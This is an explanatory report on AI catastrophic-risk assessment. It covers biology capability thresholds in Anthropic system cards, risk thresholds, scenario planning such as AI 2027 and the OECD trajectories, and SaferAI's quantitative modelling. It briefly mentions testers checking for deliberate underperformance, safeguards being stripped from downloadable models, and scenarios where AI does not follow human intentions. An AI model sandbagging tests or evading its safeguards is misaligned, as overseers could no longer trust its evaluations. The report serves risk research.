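Testers must also measure the most the model can do. Attackers may find a way around its refusals, so developers often test a "helpful-only" version, with safety training reduced or left out. They give it tools and check that a low score doesn't come from refusals or deliberate underperformance. Even then, the tests might miss what an attacker could do by combining two models that would each fail alone, one that produces good ideas and another that is better at carrying them out.

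Easy, cheap tests work well for ruling an ability out. A model that can't answer exam questions about viruses is unlikely to guide someone through real work with them. But passing such a test doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because plenty of people who pass exams do poor laboratory work. Once the best models pass all the cheap tests, only the slow and expensive ones are informative.

Developers often set the threshold at expert performance. If a novice with AI help does much worse than a PhD-level specialist, they treat the bottleneck as still in place. This assumes that people well below that level can't do serious damage. The result may also be out of date within months of a release, as users discover better prompts and tools. A company can retest a model that runs on its own computers and tighten the safeguards, but it can't recall one whose weights people have already downloaded.

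### When a developer can no longer rule the ability out

Developers released some models in 2025, including Claude Opus 4, when they could neither confirm nor rule out that the models had a dangerous ability. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company applied the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3, a tier in its policy, to Claude Opus 4 although it hadn't shown that the model would help anybody build a weapon.

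From that point, the case for safety depends on what users can get the model to do, regardless of what it is capable of. Anthropic's safeguards for such models include classifiers that check conversations in real time, limits on who may bypass those checks, payments to people who report weaknesses, and security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 puts the catastrophic risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon, with these safeguards in place, at "low, but still not negligible". Capability tests alone could not produce this judgement about risk.

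Once the safeguards exist, a developer has less reason to keep measuring a model's capabilities. Anthropic acknowledges that it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the relevant protections are already in place. This is a sensible use of staff time, but it means that a model slightly above the threshold and one far above it can get the same label, although a flaw in the safeguards would matter much more for the second.

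Safeguards can change while capabilities stay the same. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the number of blocked biology requests to the model by about 85% in August 2026, because the filters were stopping too much harmless work. Anthropic kept its bar on dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology. A test of the model's abilities would give the same result before and after the change.

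### Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential and then use it. It reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists whose absence is now the main barrier to developing new weapons with similar potential.

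Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) treats it as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, based largely on a comparison with Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2, so much depends on the evidence about Mythos 5.1.

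Mythos 5.1 did very well on the automated tests. Anthropic had set a mark for each one, above which it would consider the result notable:

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | Above the mark on both parts | 75th percentile of 57 skilled people |
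| Predicting whether altered virus shells assemble | Above the mark | Score of a standard protein model |
| Designing DNA that passes screening | Met all criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens | 10 of 10 |

The model passed the only two tests that bear on new weapons, the RNA and virus-shell tests. Anthropic considers the abilities they measure necessary but not sufficient for CB-2, so passing them couldn't establish that the model had crossed the threshold, but it meant the tests could no longer rule that out.

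Biology experts tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rated its help from 0 to 4. Their median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given one of Anthropic's models a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. They found that Mythos 5.1 kept returning to the same design however they prompted it, presented optimistic plans until someone challenged them, and gave quantities that turned out to be guesses. It also sometimes misreported the conclusions of real papers, an error that only a reader who knew the field would notice. Anthropic decided that these failures disqualified the model from CB-2.

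In another exercise, five teams, each with a PhD-level biologist and a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Teams with a plant disease specialist scored only slightly higher than teams of generalists, and graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. Since CB-2 is about replacing scarce expertise, this result casts some doubt on the conclusion that the model falls short of it. However, five teams is a very small sample, and an ordinary specialist is not one of the handful of people whose expertise the threshold concerns.

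Anthropic also suspects that the helpful-only version used in testing had somewhat worse weaknesses than the finished model, and says this modestly lowers its confidence. This is a problem because ruling out a capability requires testing the model at its best. The company allowed for some of this doubt by giving Opus 5.5 the expanded biology safeguards it already used for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, although it had not found CB-2 capabilities in any of the three models. A wrong judgement would therefore do less damage than if the company applied these safeguards only to models that reached the threshold.

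Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic again judged the model to be below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the results of a new 16-hour exercise with two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare earths scenario thought they couldn't have finished in time without the model.

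Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. The teams took sixteen hours, or about two working days, so by this estimate Mythos 5.2 made them more than seven times as fast. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. Anthropic could reasonably conclude that its models were getting much faster at this work, but that the results still weren't good enough.

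It is less clear how much better the work would have to be. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on CB-2 but asks what result would have triggered the threshold, and doubts that this method would catch a sudden improvement in advance. The question about the trigger is fair, because Anthropic defines CB-2 in words, and no number of days saved or points for feasibility corresponds to replacing a world-leading specialist. The tests leave less room for judgement, but a person at Anthropic still has to decide. Anthropic can also revise the definition, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

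Outside testing doesn't fill this gap. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the external evaluators. Frontier Design had worked with Anthropic on the crop-disease exercise for Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) looked at whether Opus 5.5 would speed up AI research and says it did not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

### Deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds

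In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed using risk thresholds to give capability thresholds a firmer basis. A risk threshold limits risk directly. It might require that a model raise the probability of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by no more than a given number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues consider this more principled than a capability threshold, because people care about harm, and capabilities matter only insofar as they lead to it. A risk threshold also lets a company compare dangers. Without one, it cannot tell whether its biology threshold is stricter than its cyber threshold, or whether it is spending its safety budget in the right place.

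Their main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. They think regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable, since the public bears it, and that risk thresholds should play a more direct part if the estimates improve.

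Suppose a government decides that a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of an attack that kills 1,000 people. If five groups a year would try such an attack with the model's help, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most about 1 in 50,000. The developer would then set its capability threshold at the level of ability that produces this increase. A trial with ten people in each arm could not find that level, so setting the threshold has to rest on expert judgement. The calculation is still useful because someone has to state how many attackers they expect and how much extra risk they will accept. Outsiders can dispute those two figures more easily than the phrase "functionally substitute".

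Companies have adopted the capability thresholds that Koessler and colleagues recommend, but mostly without the numbers that were supposed to justify them. The Frontier Model Forum's survey of June 2025 found that most risk estimates were qualitative and that developers had no common numerical definition of a catastrophe. Meta came closest to their proposal by starting from the outcomes it wanted to prevent and working back to the abilities that would enable them, but it sorted models into "Moderate", "High" and "Critical" risk without attaching probabilities. Anthropic also stated its 2026 conclusions in words such as "low".

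Developers also disagree about what to compare a model with. In the 2025 survey, Anthropic compared a model's risk before safeguards with a fixed baseline from 2023, while Microsoft, Meta and Amazon asked what a model added to the tools already available. The second approach avoids penalising a company for abilities that anyone can get elsewhere, but it allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". If ten successive models each raise an attacker's chance of success by 10% of its previous level, the chance ends up 2.6 times as high. Each developer can truthfully report a small increase, whereas a limit on total risk would take the whole rise into account.

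The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, considered more of the surrounding conditions in their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). The framework covers the environment in which people use a model, the source of the threat, and the capability that would enable the harm. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings, and its "red lines" mark what is intolerable. Below the yellow line, a developer can release a model routinely and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, the model needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. Beyond the red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment.

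An intermediate zone lets a developer act on an uncertain result, much as Anthropic's expanded safeguards do for models below CB-2, but the result remains uncertain. When the Shanghai laboratory applied the framework to leading models in July 2025, it found none beyond a red line. For biological and chemical risks, it couldn't rule out that most of them were already in the yellow zone, and it concluded that saying more would require detailed threat modelling.

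## The case for futures scenarios without probabilities

A capability threshold helps a developer decide what to do with a model it has already built, but a government planning for 2030 has to prepare for models that nobody has built yet and for how companies, criminals and rival states will use them.

Foresight practitioners, who write scenarios for governments and large companies, argue that a single forecast is misleading under deep uncertainty. Suppose half of an expert panel expects AI progress to stall and half expects AI to overtake human experts by 2030. The average of their answers is steady, moderate progress, which none of them expects, and a ministry that plans for it could be badly prepared for either outcome. Practitioners would describe several very different worlds and check whether the ministry's plan works in each, without first having to agree on which is most likely.

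The UK's Government Office for Science, in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), argues that collecting more data or calculating probabilities cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. That is too strong as a general claim, since tests like METR's narrow the range of what AI may soon be able to do. The argument is more convincing for questions no test can answer, such as whether the United States and China will cooperate, or how much autonomy companies will give their AI agents.

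### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The Government Office for Science built its first set of scenarios in a hurry, with contributions from more than 70 experts, for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. According to *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the team first listed 27 factors that were both important to the future of AI and highly uncertain. It then grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": how capable AI becomes, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. Developments that seemed fairly certain, such as some further improvement in the best models, formed the background to every scenario.

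For each critical uncertainty, the team drew an axis between two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030. At the low end of the capability axis, AI improves gradually and only responds to requests, with people overseeing it. At the high end, an early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, acts without human input, improves itself and can set its own goals. The office admits that allowing only two outcomes per axis is unrealistic, but the limit keeps the number of possible worlds manageable, at 2⁵ = 32 for five axes.

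Many of those combinations make little sense, so the team used a technique called morphological analysis to remove them. They compared each outcome with every outcome on the other axes and looked for pairs that could not plausibly occur together. There are only 40 pairs to check, and ruling out one removes the eight of the 32 combinations that contain it. The process left 13 combinations. After the experts voted, the team chose five that were sufficiently diverse and interesting and wrote a full narrative for each.

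A scenario's presence in the final five is weak evidence that it is probable, because the experts were not voting on likelihood. A scenario that most of them expected could have missed the final five because it resembled another one on the list.

### What changed in 2026

For the June 2026 edition, the office kept the method but rewrote the evidence and the narratives. It put job losses and adoption on separate axes, because people can use AI widely without losing their jobs to it. That makes six axes, with 64 possible combinations of extremes. The office did not start again from all 64, and four of the five new scenarios have a clear predecessor.

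| 2026 scenario | AI progress | Closest 2023 scenario | Main change (scores out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | AI Disappoints | Adoption lowered from 2 to 1 |
| Open Frontier | Slows | AI "Wild West" | Capability lowered from 3 to 1 |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | None | New: an economic boom with mostly secure AI |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Adoption raised from 3 to 5 |
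| Take-Off | Accelerates | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Safety lowered from 4 to 1 |

The scores are relative to what the office thinks plausible for 2030. A capability score of 1 still means AI substantially better than today's. Even in Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code.

The new edition is also less gloomy. In 2023 the office left out largely benign futures because most of its experts thought a good outcome would require government action, and the scenarios assumed no new UK action. Augmented Growth makes the set more balanced, although it assumes that allied countries agree on safety standards.

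Slow Burn and Open Frontier make a good case for the method. Both scenarios have a capability score of 1, but security scores 4 in Slow Burn, where defenders generally keep up with attackers. It scores only 2 in Open Frontier, where models that anyone can download are nearly as good as the best and attackers generally outpace defenders. A cybersecurity agency would need very different budgets in the two scenarios, but a trend line for AI capability would not distinguish them.

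The office recommends using the scenarios to stress-test policies. For example, a large UK programme to retrain office workers who lose their jobs to AI could work well in Augmented Growth, because many new jobs appear. In Transformation Economy, only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones, mostly in work that needs physical presence or human contact, so training them for another office job would be a waste. In Slow Burn, few people need the programme. The exercise shows that the plan depends on new office jobs appearing, an assumption the ministry may never have written down. The ministry could start small, watch the job market, and design courses it can adapt to other kinds of work.

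The office also suggests testing plans against sudden shocks and "backcasting", in which planners choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there.

The office puts the likelihood of each scenario outside the scope of its work, and the scenarios' design would make probabilities hard to interpret. The scenarios overlap, and the office expects the real future to mix elements of all five or move from one to another, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. They also leave out any intervention by the UK government, an omission the office called implausible in the first edition of the scenarios. A 20% probability of Take-Off would therefore mean 20% if the government did nothing, but the scenarios are meant to prompt the government to act.

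### The OECD's four rates of progress

The scenarios in the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) are narrower. They describe how capable AI might become and mostly leave aside its effects on society.

Nine indicators of human ability define each scenario, scored on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. "Metacognition", for example, covers an AI system's ability to check its own reasoning and know what it does not know. The scores for 2030 are hypothetical, and those for the "Progress Stalls" scenario match the OECD's assessment of the best AI in late 2024.

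| Indicator | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

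Each scenario comes with a pathway and a historical analogue:

- **Progress Stalls.** Larger models and more training stop bringing gains, or investment collapses, and no new invention comes to the rescue. Companies still find new uses for the AI they have. Passenger aircraft became much faster between 1930 and 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound.
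- **Progress Slows.** Researchers have already made the easy discoveries, and each further improvement costs more. Something similar happened to antibiotics, which researchers discovered rapidly from the 1940s to the 1960s and much more slowly afterwards.
- **Progress Continues.** Developers keep scaling up, or new ideas replace old ones at about the rate they have so far. The analogue is Moore's law, under which the power of computer chips doubled roughly every two years for five decades.
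- **Progress Accelerates.** Scaling and new breakthroughs continue, and AI increasingly helps to build better AI. The cost of DNA sequencing fell at a faster than exponential rate between 2000 and 2020, as new methods replaced old ones.

The analogues show that technologies have followed all four paths, but not how often each path occurs. Someone free to choose from the whole history of technology can find an example for almost any curve.

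Hobbs and colleagues also give each scenario a 50% time horizon for software tasks in mid-2030. It is four hours if progress stalls after one final doubling, two days if progress slows and each doubling takes 30% longer, 24 days if progress continues at the current rate, and over a month if progress accelerates and each doubling comes 10% faster. The OECD's scenarios therefore include capability extrapolations, which the team based on METR's data. The team's evidence ends in October 2025, and by February 2026 METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already well above the four hours given for a stall.

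Each scenario also has two variants in which some abilities advance further than others. In "Digital-Only AI", a variant of Progress Continues, AI reasons as well as in the main scenario but remains poor at physical tasks. In "Forgetful AI", it becomes more creative and better at checking its own work, but struggles to retain anything new. Such differences could greatly affect risk, since an AI system needs physical skills to run a laboratory but not to attack a bank's computers.

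Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities because they consider the evidence too weak to rule out any of the four scenarios. But they did ask nine technical experts what they expected, and the experts described levels of performance that matched Progress Slows and Progress Continues, while accepting that a much wider range was plausible. Some thought AI could broadly surpass people by 2030, and others doubted that it would match them even within decades. Reporting this in words was a sensible compromise, because it shows readers where the experts' expectations were centred without giving a percentage that none of them would have defended.

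### One storyline or many branches

*AI 2027* takes a very different approach, telling a single detailed story in which AI learns to do AI research and soon becomes far more capable than people. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts the future of AI, published it in April 2025. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text before publication to make it more engaging.

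According to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Dean, 2025), the team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then worked out what would follow, and continued until it reached an ending. It then discarded that draft and repeated the process. The team also reports drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments, companies and others, and on feedback from more than 100 people. The first ending was bleak, so the team wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises.

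The Government Office for Science says its scenarios are not predictions. *AI 2027* is closer to one. Kokotajlo told Lawfare's podcast that it described the future that seemed most likely to the team, though the real one would probably differ in many ways. The team's confidence falls as the story goes on. The AI Futures Project describes April 2027 as the last point that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". By then a fictional American company has built an AI that programs better than any human, and China has stolen it.

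The project's later tabletop exercises start from that moment and end in very different ways. The AI follows human intentions in some games but not in others. China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have ended in a world war. This variety is a reason not to take the second half of the written story too literally.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, built the branches into its scenarios from the start. It began with 25 factors and kept the nine that mattered most to decisions and depended least on one another. It dropped job losses, for example, because they follow largely from how autonomous AI becomes. It then turned each remaining factor into a yes-or-no question with a definite test. The answer for "Automated AI research" is yes if AI agents can at least triple the speed of the whole AI research and development process.

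Nine such questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team removed groups that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, such as an all-out AI race between the United States and China in which AI cannot automate research. It sorted the rest into about ten typical worlds, wrote them up year by year, and revised them with help from 20 outside experts, inviting none from industry. It considered adding likelihoods but decided that policymakers would learn more from how each future could come about.

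The published version, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, has five main scenarios with two endings each. In "Plateau", AI progress is slowing by early 2027, and the leading company gambles on a training run with five times the computing power of any public model. In one ending, the run brings only modest gains and AI shares crash, but cheap, useful tools keep spreading. In the other, the run succeeds, and a rival soon publishes a similar model for anyone to download. Outsiders strip out its safeguards within months, and hackers use it to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments.

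This pair of endings is more useful to a government than either one alone because it shows where they diverge. The government could decide now what it would do if a model of that kind were about to become downloadable. A single storyline like *AI 2027* can explore in much more depth what each actor would want at each step, but it helps readers less if events depart from it early on.

### Detail makes a story seem likelier

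Every detail a writer adds to a story can only lower the probability that the whole story comes true. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With 20 steps, it is about 1%. Yet readers tend to find a more detailed story more likely, because the details make it easier to imagine.

Professional forecasters make this mistake too. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested forecasting conference participants, many of whom used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and its average answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations, and its average was 0.47%.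 The second average was more than three times the first, presumably because the invasion supplied a reason for the break, even though the two events together cannot be more likely than the break alone.

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its own method, writing scenarios in painstaking detail, can lead writers to overestimate a scenario's likelihood. It names anchoring on one story as perhaps the biggest risk. A narrative also hides which parts its writers are sure of. As the project points out, it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability" and then carry on with the plot.

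The defence of such scenarios is that writing out the details exposes bad plans. While writing a later scenario, the team wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development. It then noticed that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. The team added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, and also changed its real-world policy priorities.

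This is a good defence of writing detailed scenarios, even if the story has only a 1% chance of coming true. It is a weaker defence of publishing one story as a best guess, because most readers will be wondering whether the story will happen rather than checking a policy for gaps. The effect should be smaller for the OECD's scenarios, as long as readers remember that the narrative is only an example. "Progress slows" covers very many possible histories, and its probability does not shrink because Hobbs and colleagues described one in detail.

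### The climate dispute over probabilities

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued in *Nature* in May 2001 that if experts did not estimate probabilities, people who knew less would do it for them, and many would treat every scenario as equally likely. A year earlier, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say which were more likely. Its next major report used them to project warming of between 1.4 and 5.8 °C by 2100. Schneider wrote that policymakers could not judge how serious the danger was without knowing whether 5.8 °C was a remote possibility or as likely as not.

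Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied that July. They argued that the twenty-first century can't be repeated and its outcomes counted, as a physicist can do with an experiment. Emissions depend on how societies develop and what they choose to do, including in response to the scenarios. They concluded that attaching probabilities would replace an honest statement of uncertainty with expert opinions that looked more scientific than they were.

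Schneider was right about how people read scenarios, and equal weighting is a particularly bad way to fill in the missing probabilities. Take-Off is one of five scenarios in the UK's 2026 edition, so equal weighting would give it a probability of 20%. But it is also one of three rates of AI progress, and weighting those equally would give it 33%. In the 2023 edition, two of the five scenarios had the highest capability score. In 2026 only one did, because the office had merged two scenarios that overlapped. A reader who counted scenarios would conclude that the chance of extremely capable AI had halved over those three years, even though AI had improved dramatically.

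Counting scenarios also ignores why they were chosen. The Centre for Future Generations left out worlds with powerful downloadable models and no large-scale misuse, which it considered plausible but less relevant to policy than worlds with misuse. The share of its scenarios that end in misuse therefore reflects what it wanted governments to think about.

Users weight the scenarios even when the authors refuse to. When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the government's scenarios, it treated highly capable AI as a given and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, which for its purposes gave the two slow scenarios zero weight. It did this because it wanted to know how the health service would cope with advanced AI. But a plan that works in all three remaining scenarios could still waste a lot of money if AI progress slows, and testing it against only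 those three would not reveal that.

Later climate scenarios show how badly scenarios without probabilities can be misread. Around 2011, climate researchers adopted four new pathways, again without probabilities. The highest, RCP8.5, was named for the 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre that it would produce by 2100. It described a world with high emissions and no climate policy, and it was near the top of the published range. Many scientific papers and news stories nevertheless called it "business as usual", so it became the standard picture of where the world was heading.

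Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that it was misleading to present RCP8.5, a high-emissions climate scenario, as business as usual. One of their reasons was that reaching its emissions would generally take a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues disagreed that same year. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had followed RCP8.5 to within 1%, and they considered it useful for planning to mid-century. Both had a point, because a pathway can match recent emissions and still be a poor guide to 2100.

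Probabilities might have prevented some of this misuse, but they could easily have been wrong. Solar power became cheap much faster than most energy modellers had expected, so odds from 2001 would probably have given too much weight to coal. That supports Grübler and Nakicenovic's warning about false precision. Still, a note that scenarios are not predictions is not enough, since people misused RCP8.5 even though they could have read such notes. Authors can at least say in words which scenarios their experts expect, as Hobbs and colleagues did, and which they included only as a test. Schneider would have wanted a number too, and his case is stronger for a narrow, well-defined event, such as a successful attack on a power grid within the next year, than for a century of human history.

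## The case for putting numbers on risk scenarios

Risk modellers study narrow events, such as an attack on a power grid, and estimate how likely each step on the path to harm is. They then combine the estimates into a figure such as the expected damage per year.

A capability score is only one input to a numerical risk estimate, and a causal path without numbers doesn't show which defence is worth paying for. Suppose a hospital can afford either better email filters or better backups. Both would help against ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment, but a diagram of the attack doesn't show which would prevent more damage. Touzet and colleagues therefore want modellers to build scenarios and estimate probabilities together.

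Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. If a company predicts that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime, almost any later figure will fit, but if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and damage stays flat, something in its model is wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument and points to aviation as an example of what numbers make possible. US rules require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. A regulator can't enforce a limit like that for AI until somebody can estimate the risk it limits.

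The argument that numbers make mistakes easier to find is stronger for large effects than for small ones. According to *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, nobody could directly detect a modest rise in damage due to AI, because victims report so little and definitions of cybercrime change so much. A tenfold rise would be hard to miss, but a model that predicted a 20% rise could be wrong for years without anyone noticing.

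### From reactor accidents to AI

Engineers call this method probabilistic risk assessment. It became prominent during the Apollo space programme (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, 2025). Its first large-scale test was the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The study used two kinds of diagram.

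A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards to its causes. Suppose a reactor loses cooling only if the main pump and the backup pump both fail, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year. The two causes meet at an "AND" gate, where the analyst multiplies the probabilities and gets 1 in 10,000. If either of two faults would be enough, they meet at an "OR" gate, where the probability is

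P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

An event tree runs in the other direction. It starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches each time a safety system or an operator may succeed or fail. Each branch ends in an outcome, and the probabilities along the branch give that outcome's likelihood.

The pump calculation assumes the two failures are independent. If a power cut with a 1 in 1,000 chance would stop both pumps, the real probability of losing cooling is about 11 in 10,000, or 11 times the first answer. Engineers call the power cut a common cause, and it is easy to miss because each pump's record may look fine.

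Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed fault and event trees as a method but was certain that the study's margins of error were too narrow. The group couldn't say by how much, or whether the central estimate was too high or too low. Its reasons included thin data and the difficulty of putting numbers on failures with a common cause. In January 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable.

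Two months later, a stuck valve and a series of operator errors led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but the study had found that small leaks and human error contributed heavily to the risk. It had identified the right kind of accident, even though its estimate of the total risk was unreliable.

SaferAI's researchers have made the comparison with 1975 themselves. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about their work, says the first estimates will probably be imperfect and expresses hope that specific disagreements will improve them. The researchers began with cyberattacks, partly because MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue, already divides these into standard stages. Jackson and colleagues note that no equivalent exists for chemical and biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control.

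### SaferAI's six steps

Murray and colleagues first choose which scenarios to model by combining types of attacker, target and method. Their example lists give 560 combinations, far too many to model, so they remove the implausible ones, such as an amateur attacking a well-guarded defence network. They favour combinations that have occurred before and those where AI could make a large difference. This leaves out some entirely new dangers, such as an AI agent attacking on its own initiative, but they consider that acceptable for a forecast of the next 12 months.

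The second step is to break each scenario into quantities that an expert can estimate:

R = N × F × P × D

Here N is the number of attackers, F is the number of attempts each makes per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, D is the damage per success, and R is the expected damage per year. The modellers break P down by stage of the attack, using AND and OR gates.

Choosing how finely to divide P is difficult. Small steps are easier to estimate and show where a defence would help most. But a detailed model counts only the listed routes into a network, while an expert who makes a single estimate of whether a spy agency can get in can draw on a general sense of every possible route. SaferAI assumes in its gates that no unlisted route exists, which tends to make the total too low.

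*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2025) divides the risk from destructive, self-spreading software into attackers' capability, their willingness to use it, and the resulting damage. This division helps because tests of an AI model provide evidence about capability but very little about willingness.

The third step is to estimate every quantity for a world with little or no AI, mostly from incident reports and past attacks. A specialist then reviews the estimates. Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer by secretly falsifying three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer and three false probabilities.

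In the fourth step, SaferAI's modellers choose evidence about what AI can do. Uplift trials would be more informative, but they are expensive and soon out of date, so the modellers use benchmarks. The benchmark must be relevant to the scenario and too hard for current models to complete. They rank the benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five.

The fifth step links the benchmark to the scenario. For each selected task, experts imagine an AI system that can reliably do that task and every easier one, but usually fails at anything harder. They then estimate each quantity in the scenario for attackers who have that system. After that, anyone can test a new AI model, find the hardest task it completes, and look up the estimated risk without asking the experts again. However, the link between the test score and the harm still depends entirely on the experts' judgement.

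SaferAI collects these judgements through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining and combining numerical estimates. Experts first work alone, giving the lowest and highest plausible values for each quantity, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. They then discuss their reasons as a group and answer again in private. A single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work.

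The sixth step is to turn the ranges into probability distributions and combine them. For a probability, the team uses a Beta distribution, which can't go below 0 or above 1:

f(p) ∝ p^(α−1) × (1−p)^(β−1)

The average of a beta distribution is α/(α+β). With α = 4 and β = 6, the average is 0.4 and the curve is wide. Raising α to 40 and β to 60 keeps the average at 0.4 but makes the curve much narrower, as it would be for a more confident expert.

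Numbers of attackers and dollars of damage can exceed 1, so for these the team uses a stretched version called the PERT distribution. Its average is

μ = (a + 4m + b)/6

where m is the most likely value and a and b are the ends of the range, which the software chooses to match the expert's answers. If 10 attempts a year is most likely and the range runs from 5 to 40, the average is 14.2. If the range runs from 5 to 15, the average is 10, although the most likely value hasn't changed.

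A computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which replaces one difficult calculation with many random draws. In each run, it picks an expert, draws one value for each quantity from that expert's distributions, and calculates R. All the values in a run come from the same expert because someone who is pessimistic about one quantity may be pessimistic about the others too. The team can use the resulting distribution to report, for example, a 90% chance that expected damage exceeds a given amount.

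That distribution describes how unsure the experts are about average yearly damage, not how much damage varies from year to year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the total when a few rare disasters cause most of the damage, and recommend modelling such disasters separately.

### A toy model

In this invented example, criminals attempt a three-step attack 10 times a year. Each successful attack causes $50 million in harm. AI then increases the number of attempts and makes each step more likely to succeed.

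| Quantity | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10 | 15 | × 1.5 |
| Chance of step 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | × 1.2 |
| Chance of step 2, after step 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | × 1.25 |
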